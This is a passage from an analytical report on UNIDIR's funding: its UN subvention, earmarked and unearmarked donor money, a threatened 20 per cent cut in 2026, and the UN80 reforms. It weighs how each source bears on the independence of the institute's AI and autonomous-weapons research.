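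The study does not measure bias, and roads and schools are easier to evaluate than policy reports. But the administrative burden probably applies to UNIDIR too, since its staff also write proposals and account for separate grants. This work can take time away from research even when donors don't want to influence it.

The 2025 savings measures also affect the AI team. UNIDIR froze hiring, limited travel, stopped expanding its office space and left the post of Deputy Director empty. Its New York liaison post has been vacant since mid-2023. In 2026, a temporary officer at a lower grade is to cover the liaison work together with Persi Paoli, who already runs the Security and Technology Programme.

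UNIDIR sets its contract researchers' pay in dollars and does not adjust it for exchange rates, so a weaker dollar leaves those in Geneva worse off. It gave them small annual rises from 2023 to 2025 but had budgeted none for 2026, and it says this makes it harder to keep the best researchers. Contract researchers also have a reason to avoid upsetting a donor whose next grant may pay for their next contract. There is no public evidence that anyone at UNIDIR has softened a finding for this reason, but such self-censorship would rarely be visible in a published report.

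## Whether a larger UN grant would make the research more independent

Since at least 2005, UNIDIR's Board of Trustees has argued that the people who run the institute should not depend on donors for their pay. A Director whose salary comes from the UN regular budget can turn down a grant, or publish work that a large donor dislikes, without risking their job. Friedensnews' *United Nations Disarmament Report* (2010), a blog's summary of UNIDIR's 2010 report, calls the UN subvention "the guarantee of the independence of UNIDIR". According to UNIDIR, the Secretary-General gave much the same reason in 2018 for having the UN pay the Director.

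The other argument for a larger UN grant is that donors like to pay for projects, but few want to pay for running costs such as a finance officer's salary. Between 2012 and 2015, UNIDIR warned that its project money was growing while the money for running the institute shrank. Jarmo Sareva, then the Director, repeated the warning to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in his *Statement during Thematic Discussion on Disarmament Machinery* (Sareva, 2017). In 2018, only 10 per cent of voluntary contributions went to the operating budget.

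In the same speech, however, Sareva said that UNIDIR is only as attractive to funders as its latest work, which keeps it "constantly held accountable", and he called this a strength. A guaranteed grant would weaken that accountability a little, although Sareva did not draw this conclusion and was asking for a larger grant at the time.

He also said that some member states, which he did not name, wanted UNIDIR to cut costs and reduce its presence in Geneva by relying more on partnerships. Sareva objected that UNIDIR could end up "rubber-stamping work by national research institutes". That would also reduce its independence, arguably more than depending on a varied group of donors does.

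### How the grant grew

In resolution 60/89 of 2005, the General Assembly backed the Board's view that the regular budget should pay for core staff. But according to Friedensnews, the extra money was to come from within existing resources, which in UN budgeting usually means that no money is added. In 2009 the subvention covered about 20 per cent of core staff costs. For 2014 and 2015 together it was $577,800, or about $289,000 a year.

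States tried again in 2015. After long negotiations, they agreed that the Secretary-General would propose a one-off increase for 2018 and 2019 and that outside consultants would review how UNIDIR was funded and run. Sareva called this a "delicate compromise". An internal UN assessment in 2016 concluded that the institute needed a core staff of four.

The UN's budget advisory committee, whose experts examine spending requests before states vote on them, endorsed the increase twice. Sareva still feared that the Assembly's budget committee would reject it because UNIDIR's accounts for 2016 showed a surplus of $1.1 million. He called the surplus illusory, since 81 per cent of it was for work that donors had already funded for 2017.

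The UN General Assembly approved $750,000 for 2018–2019 (*Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for the biennium 2018–2019*, 2017). That was about $200,000 more than two ordinary years at about $275,000 each, but UNIDIR received only $271,900 in 2018, less than the year before. Some of the extra money may have paid for the outside review, which the Secretary-General had included in the same budget proposal.

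The consultants worked from January to May 2018, and the Secretary-General based his report on their findings. He recommended that the subvention pay for the Director, at least one more management post, and the briefings and events it covers today. He also wanted UNIDIR to move from separate projects to multi-year programmes, and the Board reviewed the institute's plan for this in 2019, according to the United Nations (2019).

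The Assembly's disarmament committee took no action on the Secretary-General's report. For 2021 he requested $276,200, enough to fund only the Director (United Nations, 2020). The Board had meanwhile kept recommending a larger grant.

The budget advisers do not seem to have caused the delay. They recommended the full $275,000 requested for 2020 (United Nations, 2019). They did question some of UNIDIR's figures, including a projected fall in one category of spending from $1.5 million to $48,000 in a year. Most of the $1.5 million was for researchers' contracts. But the Secretary-General had not asked for the larger grant he had recommended, so the advisers had no increase to approve or reject.

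The increase finally came in 2021, when the Assembly approved the Board's recommendation, according to UNIDIR's *Report of the Director* (2022). It paid for the briefings and the events outside the OECD from 2022, as UNIDIR (2023) reported. By 2024 the subvention was nearly three times the amount requested for 2021:

| Year | Subvention | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $297,500 | Director |
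| 2018 | $271,900 | Director and staff costs |
| 2021 (request) | $276,200 | Director |
| 2024 | $763,700 | Director, Executive Officer, briefings and events |
| 2025 | $786,442 | The same |

The larger grant covers much more of the cost of running the institute, and by that measure the Board got a good part of what it wanted. In 2017 the grant equalled 29 per cent of UNIDIR's spending on institutional staff. In 2024 it equalled nearly half of the institute's spending on a wider set of costs, made up of its directorate, communications, overheads and operational support.

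The larger grant's effect on the research is harder to see. The UN subvention grew more slowly than donations, so it fell from 9 per cent of revenue in 2017 to about 6 per cent in 2025. Over the same period donors gave UNIDIR considerably more freedom. They tied 82 per cent of its resources to specific research projects in 2017, against 44 per cent of donor revenue in 2025. The two percentages may be calculated slightly differently, but the difference is large. Most of the change must have come from donors funding whole programmes, as the Secretary-General had recommended, because the subvention is too small to account for it.

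### What a UN-paid head would change for AI

In December 2024, UN General Assembly resolution 79/73, *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*, invited the Secretary-General to assess UNIDIR's needs and recommend more money if necessary, "as an exceptional measure". The Assembly adopted it by consensus, like its 2015 predecessor, which also treated extra UN money as an exception. Consensus shows broad support, but it also gives reluctant states a chance to weaken the text.

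The UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs carried out the assessment that same month. It proposed that the subvention cover five more posts, which it called part of the institute's "irreducible core". UNIDIR lists these as a Deputy Director, a Head of Communications and Partnerships, and the heads of the programmes on weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms, and security and technology. The office works closely with UNIDIR, so its assessment was less independent than the 2018 review.

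UNIDIR's annual reports do not list the cost of the five posts, but its accounts can be used to estimate a maximum. The Executive Officer, one grade above the heads, cost $317,956 in 2025, and the Director, one grade above the Deputy Director, cost $400,626. The five posts would therefore cost less than $1.7 million a year, bringing the whole subvention to less than $2.5 million, well within the limit in the statute. Donors would still pay for more than four fifths of UNIDIR's spending.

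For AI research, the important post is the Head of the Security and Technology Programme. If the UN paid for it, the head could refuse an unsuitable grant without risking their salary, and could keep planning research after a large grant ended. The head's liaison work in New York also benefits the whole institute, so donors to the technology programme have no obvious reason to fund it.

The change would also free up less than $318,000 a year in donor money, or under 9 per cent of the programme's estimated cost. If the head's salary comes from money given to the whole programme, UNIDIR could spend the savings on an AI question that no donor had asked about. If the salary comes from the budgets of specific projects, the savings would have to stay in those projects or go back to the donors.

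A UN-paid head would still have to raise money from donors for the programme's other 19.5 positions. A head who no longer fears for their own job may still avoid offending a government that pays for three colleagues. The researchers who write the reports on autonomous weapons would still be on short contracts, and donors would still decide which of the proposed projects to fund. The reform would help by protecting the person best placed to refuse a donor, but refusing would still put the programme's funding at risk.

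### The funding crisis and the threatened cut

The assessment came when the UN was short of cash. Early in 2025 the Secretary-General told member states that spending had been restricted in six of the previous seven years, and announced new measures to save cash (United Nations, 2025). In its report that July, UNIDIR was still counting on a proposed increase. It did not receive the full 2025 subvention until late in the year, so it presumably had to use other money to pay its Director in the meantime.

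By the time of its July 2026 report, UNIDIR had asked to be exempted from a 20 per cent cut that the UN had applied widely across its 2026 budget. The cut would reduce UNIDIR's UN grant by $157,288 to $629,154, and UNIDIR warned that this would jeopardise everything the grant pays for.

This is true of the Executive Officer, the briefings and the events, but much less so of the Director. The two posts cost $718,582 in 2025, and the reduced grant would fall $89,428 short of that even if UNIDIR cancelled all the briefings and events. But if UNIDIR paid for the Director first, the grant would fully cover that post, which matters most to the argument about independence, and about 72 per cent of the Executive Officer's.

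UNIDIR did not report a decision on the exemption in July 2026, and its accounts do not make clear whether the UN cut the grant. It received $154,240 of the subvention in the first quarter. That is exactly a fifth of $771,200, which rounds to the $771,000 that UNIDIR projects for the whole year from the subvention and other UN bodies. The payment could be one of four equal instalments of a $771,200 grant that the UN had cut by 20 per cent, or it could equally be a first instalment of 20 per cent on an uncut grant.

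UNIDIR projects the same $771,000 for 2027. It therefore seems to be planning for a subvention close to the current one, without the five posts. (The projection is UNIDIR's own and is not a UN budget decision.)

Cuts to the wider UN budget make an increase unlikely for now. The Assembly approved $3.45 billion for 2026, with almost 19 per cent fewer posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The five UNIDIR posts would add less than 0.05 per cent to that total, so the UN could afford them. The bigger obstacle is that other departments are losing staff, and governments and managers would ask why a research institute should gain some.

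With a larger grant, UNIDIR would also have lost more money to a cut. If the UN had been paying for all seven posts, a 20 per cent cut could have removed nearly $500,000, more than any one post costs.

Donors were hardly more reliable than the UN in 2025. A freeze on American funding early in the year immediately affected six posts at UNIDIR. Contributions from the United States fell from $1.8 million in 2024 to $149,589, a drop about twice the size of the UN subvention. Germany gave $1.5 million less than the year before. But the European Union, Italy and Spain together gave $2.1 million more, which made up for about two thirds of the American and German cuts. UNIDIR could not replace a late UN payment in the same way, because the subvention comes from a single source.

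### UN80 and the institute's autonomy

UNIDIR could lose independence to the UN as well as to donors. The UN80 Initiative, the Secretary-General's reform and savings programme, puts pressure on UN bodies to share work and avoid duplication. UNIDIR says it is ready for closer "strategic alignment" with the Office for Disarmament Affairs while keeping the autonomy its statute gives it. Its report does not mention a merger.

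Alignment between UNIDIR and the office could be harmless, since they already run courses and seminars together and planning them jointly may save money. But the office is part of the Secretariat and works for the Secretary-General, whereas UNIDIR is supposed to choose its research independently. If alignment extended to the research agenda, UNIDIR might find it harder to publish work on autonomous weapons that questioned the Secretary-General's position, though there is no sign that this has happened.

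UNIDIR has some protection because the Assembly approved its statute and, in December 2024, emphasised its importance as a "stand-alone, autonomous institution", months before the Secretary-General launched UN80. A larger subvention would not remove this protection, but it would give the Secretariat and the Assembly's budget committee more influence over which senior posts UNIDIR could keep.

### Unearmarked gifts and reserves

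In resolution 79/73 the Assembly linked extra UN money to UNIDIR's financial stability. It mentioned the institute's independence and impartiality only in its appeal to donors for longer-term and less restricted gifts. UNIDIR similarly described the decline in unearmarked funding as a risk to its autonomy in its 2024 report.

Unearmarked gifts would give UNIDIR more freedom to choose its research topics than a larger UN subvention would, because the subvention can only pay for named posts and events. In 2025 UNIDIR received more from unearmarked gifts than from the subvention. But donors can stop giving at any time, so a Director who relies on these gifts for salaries must again worry about what donors think.

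A multi-year grant makes researchers' jobs more secure, which may make them more willing to write something unwelcome, but the government providing it can still decide exactly what the money is for. UNIDIR signed eight new multi-year agreements in 2024, yet the unearmarked share of its funding fell by a percentage point that year. Almost all donors also told UNIDIR they would be more cautious in 2025, so it may struggle to get more of these agreements.

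UNIDIR has also looked for more private and other non-state donors. Their number rose from two to nine in 2024, but they provided only 2 per cent of donor revenue. Companies that sell AI would bring their own conflicts of interest.

The reserve gives UNIDIR time to replace lost funding. A reserve of 15 to 20 per cent of the spending projected for 2026 would be $2.1 million to $2.8 million, enough to run the institute for eight to ten weeks. That could make up for the threatened cut to the subvention for more than a decade, or keep a small AI team employed while UNIDIR looked for a new donor. If UNIDIR lost a donor the size of Germany, the reserve could fill the gap for a little over a year at most.

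Building the reserve uses unearmarked money that could otherwise pay for research no donor has requested. The reserve may also make a larger subvention harder to get. Sareva had to defend a surplus of $1.1 million in 2017, and a government looking for savings could easily object to the $10.6 million that UNIDIR held at the end of 2025.
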